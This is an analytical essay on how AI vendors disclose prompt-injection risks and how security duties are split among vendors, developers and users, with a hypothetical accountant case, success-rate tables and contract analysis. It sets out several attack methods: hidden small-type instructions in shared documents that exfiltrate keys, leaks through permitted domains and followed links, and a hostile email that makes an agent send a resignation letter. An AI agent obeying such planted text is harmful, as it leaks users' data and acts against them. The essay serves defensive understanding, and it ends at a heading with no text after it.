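# Who is responsible for AI security risks that vendors disclose in their documentation

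## How an AI product comes to carry a documented security risk

A documented security risk is a weakness that a company describes in its published material but has not removed. Software makers have long shipped products with known flaws and listed them in release notes. AI products have a further weakness, which is much harder to schedule for repair, in that outsiders can steer the product with text they write. Vendors, the companies that make and supply these products, describe this weakness in help pages, warning dialogs and security policies. They ask the developers who build software on top of the product and the people who use it to guard against the weakness. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) that some network features carry risks that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address, and that users should be able to decide whether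 to take them on.

### Agents and their tools

The weakness matters most in agents, AI systems that take actions through tools. Plain chatbots and agents both use a large language model, but a chatbot produces text for a person to read, while an agent's software turns the model's output into actions. For example, when the model produces a request to open a file, the software opens it and adds its contents to the text the model is working from. The model then produces the next request, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

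*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, lists the usual parts of an agent as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Each part gives an attacker another way in, and even a web search exposes the model to text written by strangers.

Anthropic makes Cowork, an agent that works with a person's files, browser and apps. Its help page, *Use Claude Cowork safely*, distinguishes read tools, which let the model see things such as an inbox, from write tools, which let it change things by, for example, deleting a file, running a command or clicking on the screen. Users and developers can add more tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The MCP specification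 leaves much of the security work to the developers who adopt the protocol.

### A summary that leaks a file

In a hypothetical case, an accountant has an AI assistant that can read the files on her computer and reach the internet. A stranger posing as a new client sends her a long document, and she asks the assistant to summarise it. The stranger has included a paragraph, in type too small for her to notice, that tells AI assistants to find a certain file and send its contents to an outside address. The software passes the whole document to the model, which outputs a request to open the file and then a request to contact the address. The software carries out both requests because the accountant gave the assistant those powers when she set it up, and then it gives her the summary. The stranger gets the file's contents without guessing a password or relying on a malfunction in the code.

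Security researchers call it prompt injection when a model follows an attacker's text as if it were an instruction. The injection is indirect when, as here, the text is in a document, web page or message that the model reads. Sending a user's data to an attacker without authorisation is called data exfiltration. The case is invented, but a similar attack has been demonstrated. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) describes how the researcher Michael Bargury hid a 300-word prompt, in white size-one type, in a document shared to a victim's Google Drive. When the victim asked ChatGPT to summarise a meeting, the hidden prompt directed it instead to search the drive for access keys and send them to an outside server.

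*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) says such a theft requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", listed well over a dozen products in which researchers had shown the attack since April 2023. He noted that vendors fixed almost all of those cases promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. The models remained prone to following instructions in untrusted content. A user who connects tools from several makers can also recreate all three conditions in a combination that no single vendor controls.

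Willison also separates prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into breaking its own rules. Some vendors, however, call a user's attempt to override the rules "direct" prompt injection. The distinction matters greatly for responsibility, because a user who jailbreaks a model is the attacker, whereas the accountant is the victim.

### Why models mix up data and instructions

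Older software had a similar problem. Many websites use what visitors type into a form to build commands in SQL, a language for querying databases, and attackers found that they could type in commands of their own. Parameterised queries fixed this by having the developer set the structure of the command first, so that the database treats whatever the visitor types as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the same fix does not work for language models. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and the user's request and the stranger's document arrive in the same sequence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that SQL has a grammar that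 lets a program tell code from data. English has no such grammar, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

Vendors label which passages in the sequence come from the user, which from a tool and which from the model's own reasoning, and training is supposed to teach the model to give tool output no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these labels register inside the model. They wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained a simple classifier to tell the labels apart from the model's internal activity, so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. Then they gave it passages whose style contradicted their label. In one test conversation, text that sounded like the model's own reasoning but carried the user's label scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text. The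 classifier's scores also predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Newer models resist far more attacks than older ones did, but their resistance is not guaranteed. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in one shared space with nothing enforcing a separation. The last condition is important because engineers can enforce separation in the software around the model. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone can trick it into using powers they lack themselves, and he advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a risk to reduce and manage. He suggests that a language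 model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### Sandboxes and permission prompts

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, three universities and two security organizations, also starts from the premise that engineers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce the rules outside it. Two of the tools for this appear throughout vendors' documentation. A sandbox is an environment that limits what code or an agent can reach. A permission prompt asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it.

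Sandboxes and approval prompts both leave gaps. Cowork runs its code in a temporary, isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, but Anthropic warns that isolation does not limit what the agent reads or does through the access its user has granted. In the invented case, a sandbox would help only if it blocked the outgoing request or kept the private file out of reach. When Cowork operates the user's own screen, there is no sandbox. Users may approve a prompt without understanding it, and constant interruptions defeat the purpose of an agent. In 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for several subscription plans of its coding agent, Claude Code, as Willison noted in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. In this mode, software rather than the user approves most actions.

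### Bug, design choice, documented risk

A bug is behavior the maker did not intend. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes one in Claude Code. Anthropic required the user's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it mistakenly let one ordinary network command run without approval, and that command could send out secrets. When a vendor promises to enforce such a restriction, the restriction is a security boundary, and a way to bypass it counts as a vulnerability.

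A maker intends its design choices, including the risks they carry. One example is Antigravity, the AI code editor that Google released in November 2025. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, the security firm PromptArmor's account of an attack on the editor, describes how the settings Google recommended to new users let the agent decide when a human should review its plans and commands. Google could have required approval every time, but that would have made the product much more tiresome to use.

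Either kind of weakness becomes a documented risk once the vendor publishes it and leaves it in place. On its Windows help page, *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), Microsoft describes such a risk separately from ordinary bugs. Under "Known Issues" it lists a computer that will not go to sleep, a confusing shutdown warning and some leftover user profiles, each with a workaround or a promised fix. Much higher on the page, in a passage on why security matters, Microsoft warns that text in a document could override an agent's instructions and lead to data theft or the installation of malware. It offers no workaround there and only advises users to understand the implications before turning the feature on.

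The vendor decides which category a risk belongs in, so the categories are less firm than they look. A researcher reported that Antigravity could leak data through images, and said Google had flagged the report as intended behaviour. Within days, Google's public page for the product listed data exfiltration by prompt injection as a known issue that it was working to fix. Willison (2025) recorded both responses in a post also titled *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*.

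### Where vendors disclose the risk

Users accept the terms of service at sign-up, usually without reading them. These terms are the contract, and the vendor uses them to limit its liability, mostly in general language that would cover any failure.

Onboarding dialogs and labels appear closer to where users take the risk. Antigravity's dialog warns that file contents may lead the agent to take unsafe actions, which "can result in data exfiltration or data loss". The security firm Mindgard finds the wording too narrow and objects that users must accept it before using the editor's core functions. OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain settings, such as network access for its coding agent Codex, and plans to remove each label once it judges the safeguards good enough.

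Help pages give more detail, but users have to look them up. Anthropic gives Cowork users ten pieces of advice, such as not giving the agent access to financial documents and watching for odd behaviour. Under the heading "Your responsibility", it then tells them that they are responsible for whatever the agent does on their behalf, including messages, purchases and changes to data.

System cards are long technical documents that accompany new models and report their test results. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 includes prompt-injection tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported from the card that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios and that attacks in a more general test had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 gave average success rates of roughly 3% to 4% for indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests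 Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautioned that such percentages measure how often attacks succeed in the company's test environments, not the chance of a breach in actual use.

Vendors also disclose risks in security policies and lists of known issues, which serve mainly specialists. A security policy tells outside researchers how to report a flaw and what the vendor will accept as one. It often contains or implies a threat model, a statement of which attacks the product is meant to withstand. A list of known issues names weaknesses the vendor has already acknowledged. Some vendors also publish hardening guides, which can conflict with their marketing. Vanna.AI, a tool for querying databases in plain English, invited customers in its documentation to build it into their own web apps. After a researcher found a prompt-injection flaw, according to TechTarget's *Prompt injection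 attacks*, the company left it in place and pointed users to a guide that advised against exposing the tool to untrusted people.

A vendor may disclose a risk only after releasing the product. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, wrote in *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* that Google began publicly documenting Antigravity's issues only after researchers had started reporting them. He had reported several of the same flaws in May 2025 to the maker of Windsurf, the editor Google based Antigravity on.

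### What happens to a vulnerability report

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw customarily tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed time. The vendor's staff first triage the report by trying to reproduce the problem, then classifying the report as valid, duplicate, already known or out of scope. A valid report normally leads to a fix. The vendor may decline to act on the others, and the researcher then has to decide whether to publish anyway.

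Many vendors pay for valid reports through a bug bounty, a standing offer of money under published rules. For example, the firm Pillar Security found a way around Antigravity's Secure Mode, a setting meant for cautious users, and told Google on 6 January 2026. Google patched the flaw on 28 February and paid a bounty, according to the timeline that CyberScoop published. But in its criteria for AI products, Google (2023) excluded issues it already knew about. This exclusion stops a company from paying repeatedly for one discovery, but it also removes one reason to report a new demonstration of a documented risk. PromptArmor did not send Google a private report, on the ground that Google had already said it was aware of the danger.

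After a fix, and sometimes without one, the flaw may receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Each entry has a unique number and names the affected product. Security tools compare the catalogue with the software an organisation runs, so they tend to miss flaws with no entry. Many large vendors assign the numbers for their own products. Microsoft gave one to EchoLeak, a prompt-injection flaw that let an attacker extract data from Microsoft 365 by sending an email. The penetration tester Joshua Wright was therefore too sweeping when he later complained in his TechTarget article that prompt-injection flaws went without CVE numbers and were hard to track as a result. However, a weakness that the vendor classes as intended behaviour does not clearly qualify for an entry.

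An entry usually comes with a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where 9 and above is critical. A formula calculates the score from an assessor's answers to fixed questions, including whether the attack can come over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, whether the victim has to do something first, and how badly confidentiality, integrity and availability would suffer. The basic score measures how severe a flaw is, not how likely anyone is to exploit it.

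Suppose the vendor of the accountant's assistant had a help page warning against hostile documents. Was it up to the vendor, a developer who connected the assistant to her files, or the accountant herself to act? Was the page a real warning, meaning that she was likely to see and understand it and could follow it while still using the product for its purpose? If a researcher had reported the same weakness a month earlier, how would the vendor's handling of that report have affected her?

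## What vendors can prevent and what risk remains

The vendor of the accountant's assistant decides what the model is able to do if it follows a hostile instruction, so the vendor can do more than warn people. It could defend its help page by arguing that nobody knows how to make a language model ignore every hostile instruction, so any agent that reads strangers' documents carries some risk. That is largely right, but it doesn't follow that a warning is all the vendor can honestly offer.

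### What vendors and a government agency have said about a fix

In November 2025, Anthropic announced good results against prompt injection for its new model, Claude Opus 4.5, and for improved safeguards in its Chrome extension. In the same announcement, it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and wrote that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune.

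On 8 December 2025, David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. He also told organisations to beware of sellers who say they can "stop" the attack. On 22 December, OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

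These statements are narrower than headlines suggest. David C was judging what is likely with current models. OpenAI wrote that deterministic guarantees, which hold every time, are "challenging", but it still expected to keep lowering the real-world risk. To do this, it trained a language model by trial and error to attack Atlas, its browser agent, and then trained Atlas against the attacks that model found. In one of these attacks, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a hostile email led the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

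Opinion has shifted since then on how well specific prompt injection attacks can be blocked, but not on whether a complete fix exists. In August 2025, Schneier saw "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". By July 2026, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, still thought prevention was impossible in general but that engineers were getting much better at blocking specific cases. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

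Mick McNeil, who runs the agent company Deliverance AI, told a reporter in December 2026 that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection". *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026) reports his company's position that the banks using such agents remain accountable. That position doesn't follow from McNeil's statement alone, because vendors can do more about injections than catch them.

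### From a fooled model to a stolen file

In the accountant's case, the model followed the instructions in the stranger's paragraph, and the software then let it open an unrelated file and contact an unfamiliar address without asking her. Only the first failure depends on how easily the model is fooled. The others result from ordinary software decisions, which engineers can control with rules outside the model.

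David C recommends putting most of the effort there. He advises designers to assume that an attacker who manipulates the model can directly use every tool it has, and to limit those tools accordingly. Willison goes further, saying that the only reliable defence against data theft is to completely remove one of his three conditions: private data, untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The last is generally the easiest to remove.

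Willison explained part of his reasoning when he disagreed with *The Economist*, which had suggested in September 2025 that AI engineers should learn from the Victorians, who overbuilt because they could not trust their iron. He agreed that language models are unreliable but thought the analogy failed for security, because an attacker looks for the weakest point and so "99% is a failing grade". That seems right about stacking imperfect filters when the same trick might get past all of them. It applies less to layers of a different kind, such as a blocked network connection, which an attacker cannot reopen by rewording a prompt.

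Blocking the routes by which data can leave does not prevent every harm. The resignation letter, for example, involved no theft. David C describes a CV with hidden text telling a recruiter's model to approve the candidate, where the harm is the model's answer itself. Matthias Urlichs, a reader commenting on Schneier's blog, made a similar point about a proposal with a hidden instruction not to report its obvious inconsistencies. A sandbox would not block a summary that omitted them.

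### Controls that limit the damage, and what they cost

A vendor can sandbox an agent by giving it access only to what the task needs and having the operating system refuse requests for anything else. A sandbox holding just the client's document would have kept the accountant's private file from the stranger, but it would also have kept the agent from looking up last year's accounts. An attacker can reach any folder she adds to make the agent more useful. Passwords and access keys involve the same tradeoff. Willison advises programmers to let coding agents see only keys for test accounts with strict spending limits. This reduces the loss if a key is stolen but also keeps the agent away from the live system.

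Vendors can deny network access by default, so that the software refuses outgoing connections unless they match a short list. Anthropic built a version of this into the tool Claude uses to open web pages, which originally accepted only addresses the user had typed or a search had returned. Attackers trying to steal data commonly need the model to write a new address containing that data, and the software rejects such an address no matter how persuasive the attacker's text was.

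The rule had a gap because Claude could also open links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul had used this gap to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed it by stopping the tool from following such links. The fix shows how preventing an attack can make a tool less useful, since following links from page to page is a large part of what people do on the web.

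Lists of permitted domains tend to fail more mundanely, when somebody permits a domain that can receive data. Willison collected several examples:

- Salesforce still trusted a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered it themselves.
- The email app Superhuman trusted a Google domain that also hosts forms, and the forms store whatever a request sends them.
- Google's Antigravity shipped with a default list that included a site for logging incoming requests.

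Salesforce and Superhuman fixed their lists. A deterministic control enforces its rule every time, but somebody still has to write the right rule.

**Tying network access to the user's own account.** Data can still leave through a carefully chosen domain if the attacker can have an account there, as happened when an attack used Cowork's permitted connection to Anthropic's own Files API. A stricter control checks whose account each request uses. The software that relays the agent's traffic attaches the user's credentials and refuses any others, so the agent can upload files only to the user's own storage. The vendor has to build this check for each service and inspect traffic that it could otherwise pass along unread. The check also blocks legitimate uses of a second account, so the accountant could no longer have the agent deliver a finished report to a client's storage with a key the client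 had given her.

**Confirmation before risky actions.** OpenAI designed Atlas to show a permission prompt before actions such as purchases and sending email. It also advises people to work logged out where they can and to give the agent narrow tasks. A flaw that the firm Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome gives some indication of how much confirmation helps. Another browser extension could trigger Claude's built-in tasks and have it read the user's Gmail. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that Manifold rated the flaw high by default and critical once the user had turned on a mode called "Act without asking".

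An agent that has to wait for the user's approval cannot finish a job overnight. The vendor must also guess in advance which actions are risky. Microsoft let its Copilot Cowork agent email the user's own inbox without approval, but Willison noted that images in those messages could leak data when the user opened them.

Anthropic has been moving this judgement from the user to software. *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from August 2026, describes a classifier that compares each action Claude is about to take with what the user asked for, and blocks the action if the two do not match. This saves users time, but it makes them rely on another detector that can make mistakes. Users can go back to approving actions by hand, and company administrators can restrict the extension to approved domains. Anthropic gave no figure for how many legitimate actions the classifier blocks.

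Filters that scan incoming text can also miss attacks. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* points out that an attacker can hide an instruction in a puzzle or role-play that the main model can decode but a small filter model cannot. A filter as capable as the main model would make every prompt slower and more expensive to process.

**Keeping untrusted text away from privileged tools.** David C describes a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to the level that person should have. A company wouldn't give a stranger access to its payment system, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't have that access either.

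One way to build this is with two models. The first receives only the user's request and plans the steps. The second reads the untrusted document but has no tools, and ordinary software passes its output along as plain data. In the accountant's case, the first model would plan to summarise the document and display the result. The stranger's paragraph could still distort the summary, but it could not add a step that opens another file.

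This design probably restricts agents the most. The Record noted that the social-media proposal's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The accountant couldn't have the agent read a client's letter and do whatever the client asked, because the design doesn't let the agent's next action depend on untrusted text.

So vendors have a real case. Each control takes away something that customers want, and an agent with all of them switched on might not be worth buying. But this is a different case from the one about impossibility. A vendor who says it cannot prevent every injection is correct. When it says it cannot prevent the theft of an unrelated file, it usually means that prevention would cost too much in usefulness, and outsiders can examine that statement product by product. (American courts ask something similar when they consider alternative designs.)

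### Measured success rates in 2026

A published success rate means little without the number of attempts, the kind of attacker and the safeguards in use. The February figures below come from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, as VentureBeat reported them. The July figures come from the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injection, which Schneier quoted. Anthropic published the browser figures in August, using attacks sourced by professional red-teamers, who attack products to test them. The two rows on Claude Code's auto mode come from *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026).

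| Model or product | Attacker or test | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Anthropic's test | 1 | None | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Anthropic's test | 200 | None | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Anthropic's test | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | None reported | 3.1% / 20.0% |
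| Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | None reported | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| Opus 5, in a browser | Professional red-teamers' attacks | Not given | None | 3.8% |
| Opus 5, in a browser | Professional red-teamers' attacks | Not given | Text probes and action classifier | 0% |
| Fable 5, in a browser | Professional red-teamers' attacks | Not given | Text probes and action classifier | 0.3% |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Outside firm, 72 scenarios | 10 per scenario | Auto mode | 0.00% |
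| Claude Code, auto mode | One researcher's targeted attack | Small sample | Auto mode | 60–80% |

The risk of a successful attack depends heavily on where the agent works, and also on which model it uses. Most attackers given 200 tries succeeded against Opus 4.6 when it operated a screen, but it resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In the Gray Swan test, 16.5% of attackers succeeded within 15 attempts against Muse Spark, the best model from outside Anthropic. For Luna, another variant of GPT-5.6, the figure was 43.9%, about 22 times the rate for Opus 5. A company that builds on a weaker model is making a security decision for users who may never learn which model they have.

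Later models have done well. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported that robustness score in October, which implies a failure rate of about 2.9%. Anthropic tested again for Fable 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) covers prompt injection in a separate part of his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

However, the tests go out of date. In November 2025, Anthropic gave an in-house attacker 100 attempts in each test environment and let it combine known techniques. New safeguards cut its success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. By August 2026, newer models had brought the rate on that evaluation down to zero, so Anthropic retired it and used stronger attacks. Those attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% of the time with the best safeguards from November 2025. Anthropic had also changed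 some test settings, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable. Even so, safeguards that greatly reduced the success of the old attacks had little effect on the new ones. The zero rates from August 2026 may also fail to hold against later attacks.

Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test auto mode, and none of the firm's 720 runs ended in a successful attack. If the runs were independent, that result would rule out a true success rate much above 0.4%, but only for attacks like the ones the firm tried. Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for this product, and it succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. That was enough to show that the 0.00% figure did not cover an attacker like him. Heaton thinks readers take such numbers for a much broader claim than the test can support, though he does not think the original number was dishonest.

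In *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks, PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has an interest in finding such failures, much as vendors have an interest in low attack success rates.

### How small rates add up

The following example is invented. Suppose that each hostile document the accountant opens has a probability *p* of fooling her assistant, and that she meets *n* of them over the years. Each document fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the outcomes are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

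1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 200, the chance is about 87%. With *p* at 0.1%, it is about 18%. To keep it below 1% over 200 hostile documents, the vendor would need *p* to be around 0.005%, or one in 20,000. But *n* counts only hostile documents, so if she opens 200 documents and two are hostile, the chance is about 2% with *p* at 1%.

Independence means that the result for one document does not help predict the result for the next. Real attacks are not independent, which can be checked against published success rates. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that 4.7% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 in an earlier Gray Swan test. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because some situations are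 easy to attack and others are very hard, so an attacker who has failed many times is probably facing a hard one and will keep failing.

In the extreme case, all 200 of the accountant's documents contain the same attack, and the assistant either always resists it or never does. Her chance of at least one theft would then be only 1%, rather than the 87% the formula gives, but if the attack worked, she would be robbed 200 times. The average number of thefts is two in both cases. The lower chance of any theft is not very reassuring for a vendor with millions of users, because one successful attack could work on many of them at once.

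The formula can also underestimate the risk, because it holds *p* fixed while a capable attacker learns from failures and changes the attack, as Rehberger did. David C sees this as an opportunity for defenders, because an attacker who has to refine an attack will probably leave a trail of failed tool calls that they could notice.

Controls outside the model can also reduce the risk. Let *q* be the probability that an injection causes harm once it has fooled the model. The risk per document is then *p* × *q*, if the two are independent. Suppose *p* stays at 1%, but the vendor adds controls that stop nine out of ten successful injections from causing harm. The accountant's risk over 200 hostile documents drops from 87% to 18%, the same improvement she would get from a model ten times harder to fool. If the software gives the assistant no way to send anything out, *q* for data theft is zero,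 so that risk is zero whatever the value of *p*. She could still get a summary that the stranger had slanted.

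## How vendors divide security duties with users

Vendors often leave customers to turn on the controls that keep a manipulated model from doing damage. They usually call this arrangement shared responsibility, a term from cloud computing.

### The cloud model and its AI versions

A company that runs everything on its own machines is responsible for all of its security. Once it rents from a cloud provider, the two divide the work. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* bases the division on what the company rents. If it rents bare computing capacity, it must look after the operating system and everything it installs. If it rents a platform for building software, the provider maintains the operating system. If it rents a finished program such as webmail, it mostly has to manage its accounts and data. *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock*, from Amazon Web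 Services (AWS), separates security "of" the cloud, which is AWS's job, from security "in" the cloud, where the customer's duties depend on the service.

This works fairly well for ordinary servers because the layers tend to fail separately. The provider has failed if a burglar gets into the data centre, and the customer has failed if it publishes its own password. In the accountant's case, however, the model, the application and her own choice of files all contributed to the theft. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that when several agents work together, it can be difficult to find out which component or design choice caused an error. That makes it difficult to assign responsibility afterwards.

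Microsoft adapts the cloud model by dividing an AI product into three layers. The platform runs the model, the application is the program around it (with its plugins and data connections), and usage is how people use it. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for securing it. A customer who builds its own model on Microsoft's servers handles most of the security work. A customer who buys Copilot, Microsoft's ready-made assistant, is responsible only for the usage layer, which Microsoft describes as user training, identity and access, and data security and governance. Microsoft also writes that an application needs a safety system to inspect the content going into the model's prompt and the exchanges with plugins and data connectors. If the accountant's assistant were Copilot, catching the stranger's paragraph would seem to be Microsoft's job.

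AWS's *Prompt injection security* states that responsibility for preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer". It is part of the documentation for Bedrock, AWS's service for building applications on models from several companies. It compares the attack to SQL injection, where AWS supplies a secure database and the developer must write safe queries.

The two companies disagree less than it seems, since Copilot is a finished application and Bedrock is a service for building applications. But the comparison with SQL injection is weak, because language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries. AWS still recommends using such queries and removing special characters from input, though neither would have stopped an attack written as a paragraph of plain English. Its advice to give the application as few privileges as possible is much better, and only the developer can follow it.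 AWS therefore has good reason to make the developer responsible for what a model can do once an attack succeeds. It has less reason to make the developer responsible for how vulnerable the model is to attack, when another company trained the model and the developer cannot change it.

A newer scheme is meant to keep such duties from falling between two parties. *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (Chuvala, 2026) describes the framework that the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published on 28 May 2026. It has five layers (business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider) and requires exactly one accountable party for each activity. The coalition planned to apply it first to xAI, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI and Google's Vertex. Anthropic was not on that list, so Chuvala wrote his own version for Claude. The rule is a good one,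 but a lot depends on how the activity is worded, since no party can fully "prevent prompt injection" but one can "stop the agent from contacting unknown addresses".

### Who controls what

The table shows how these schemes apply to three kinds of product. A company buys the enterprise agent ready-made and connects it to its own systems. The self-hosted tool runs on the customer's computers.

| | Consumer chatbot | Enterprise agent | Self-hosted tool |
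|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor, if the tool calls a model over the internet; customer, if it runs a downloaded one |
| Application | Vendor | Vendor, plus whatever plugins the customer adds | The developer who wrote it and the customer who installed it |
| Settings | User, from the options the vendor offers | Customer's administrators, from the options the vendor offers | Customer |
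| Connected data | User | Customer's administrators and staff | Customer |
| Supervision | User, with some automatic checks by the vendor | Customer's staff, with some automatic checks by the vendor | Customer |

In all three columns, the customer decides what data to connect and has to monitor what happens to it. The vendor knows far more about how the model behaves but usually doesn't know how important that data is. Some products fit more than one column, and much of the argument about responsibility concerns them. For example, Anthropic supplies both the application and the model for Claude Desktop, its app for personal computers, but the app can run tools that users have installed on their own machines.

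The table also leaves out how much an agent can do. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* separates agency, the range of actions the software permits, from autonomy, how far the agent acts without a person's approval. AWS illustrates four levels with a calendar assistant. At the lowest level, the assistant can only look up free times. At the second, it proposes a meeting and waits for approval before sending the invitation. At the third, it books the best slot itself when someone asks for a meeting. At the fourth, it finds in a summary of an earlier call that six people agreed to meet, and books the best available slot without being asked.

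AWS advises customers to decide how much agency and autonomy they want and then choose controls to match. This is sensible advice for a company with a security team, but it depends on customers being able to tell how much agency and autonomy a product has. Someone who installs a calendar connector may reasonably believe that the worst it can cause is a scheduling mistake.

### What the contract adds

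Customers need to read both the responsibility chart, which sets out who should do the security work, and the terms of service, which cover who bears the loss. In *Securing generative AI*, AWS tells companies that use ready-made AI products to pay special attention to the vendor's terms, and companies that build on someone else's model to check the terms of both the service provider and the model's maker. An accountant who buys bookkeeping software built this way may have a contract only with the software company, which has its own contracts with the other two.

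The clauses that matter most to a user whose file is stolen are the disclaimer of warranties, in which the vendor declines to promise that the product will perform in a given way, and the cap on liability, which limits what the vendor will pay. In a hypothetical case, a user pays $240 a year, her contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, and the theft costs her $50,000. If the cap holds, she can recover less than half of one percent of her loss. Whether a court would enforce the cap depends on the country.

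The vendors' documentation differs in how much of an agent's conduct it makes the customer responsible for. Anthropic's help page for Cowork goes furthest, making users responsible for whatever the agent does on their behalf. AWS gives Bedrock customers the narrower responsibility of preventing the attack. Microsoft assigns responsibility to whoever performs a task, so a Copilot customer is responsible for access and data but apparently not for the application's own defences. However, Microsoft adds that an AI provider may offer security controls as configuration options, in which case the customer has the task of configuring them and is responsible for doing so.

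### How a duty moves to the user

Vendors can also shift a duty to users without mentioning responsibility, by defining the threat model narrowly. An attack that the vendor has left out of the model can then succeed without counting as a vulnerability. Some narrow threat models are fair. When Claude runs code in the claude.ai web service, the code runs on Anthropic's servers and cannot reach the user's computer, so leaving that computer out of the threat model does the user no harm. Anthropic explains in *How we contain Claude across products* that its security work for this service is mostly about protecting its own systems and keeping customers apart. In a desktop product that can run commands on the user's computer, the same omission might lead to the user losing everything on it.

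Treating a granted permission as consent also shifts responsibility to the user. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers sent Anthropic three reports about code that could run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, when a developer opened a project downloaded from someone else, Claude Code acted on the project's settings file before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed these flaws by making Claude Code wait for the answer. An attacker's settings could still run after the developer clicked yes, but that then counted as a risk the developer had accepted rather than a flaw in the product.

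Making users responsible for what they click to approve can be reasonable when only the developer using the tool knows where a project came from. It is less reasonable when users cannot tell what they are agreeing to or have stopped reading the prompts. In Anthropic's own usage data, people approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Separate permissions can also combine to allow something the user may not have agreed to. If someone lets an agent read her calendar and separately lets another tool run programs, it is not obvious that she has agreed to let calendar entries start programs.

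A vendor can also build a protection and leave the customer to turn it on. Bedrock agents come with a preliminary check that uses a model to assess whether the user's input is safe, but the developer has to enable it. AWS says the check looks at what the user typed, which was harmless in the accountant's case. According to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork*, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can have the software scan plugins for security problems. The scan is off by default and does not cover MCP servers, the programs that connect Claude to outside tools and data.

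Optional settings are useful when customers' needs differ, because a cautious bank can have its restrictions without imposing them on everyone. But after an attack, they make the customer look negligent for leaving the protection off, whereas the vendor would have looked negligent if it had offered none.

### The Claude Desktop Extensions case

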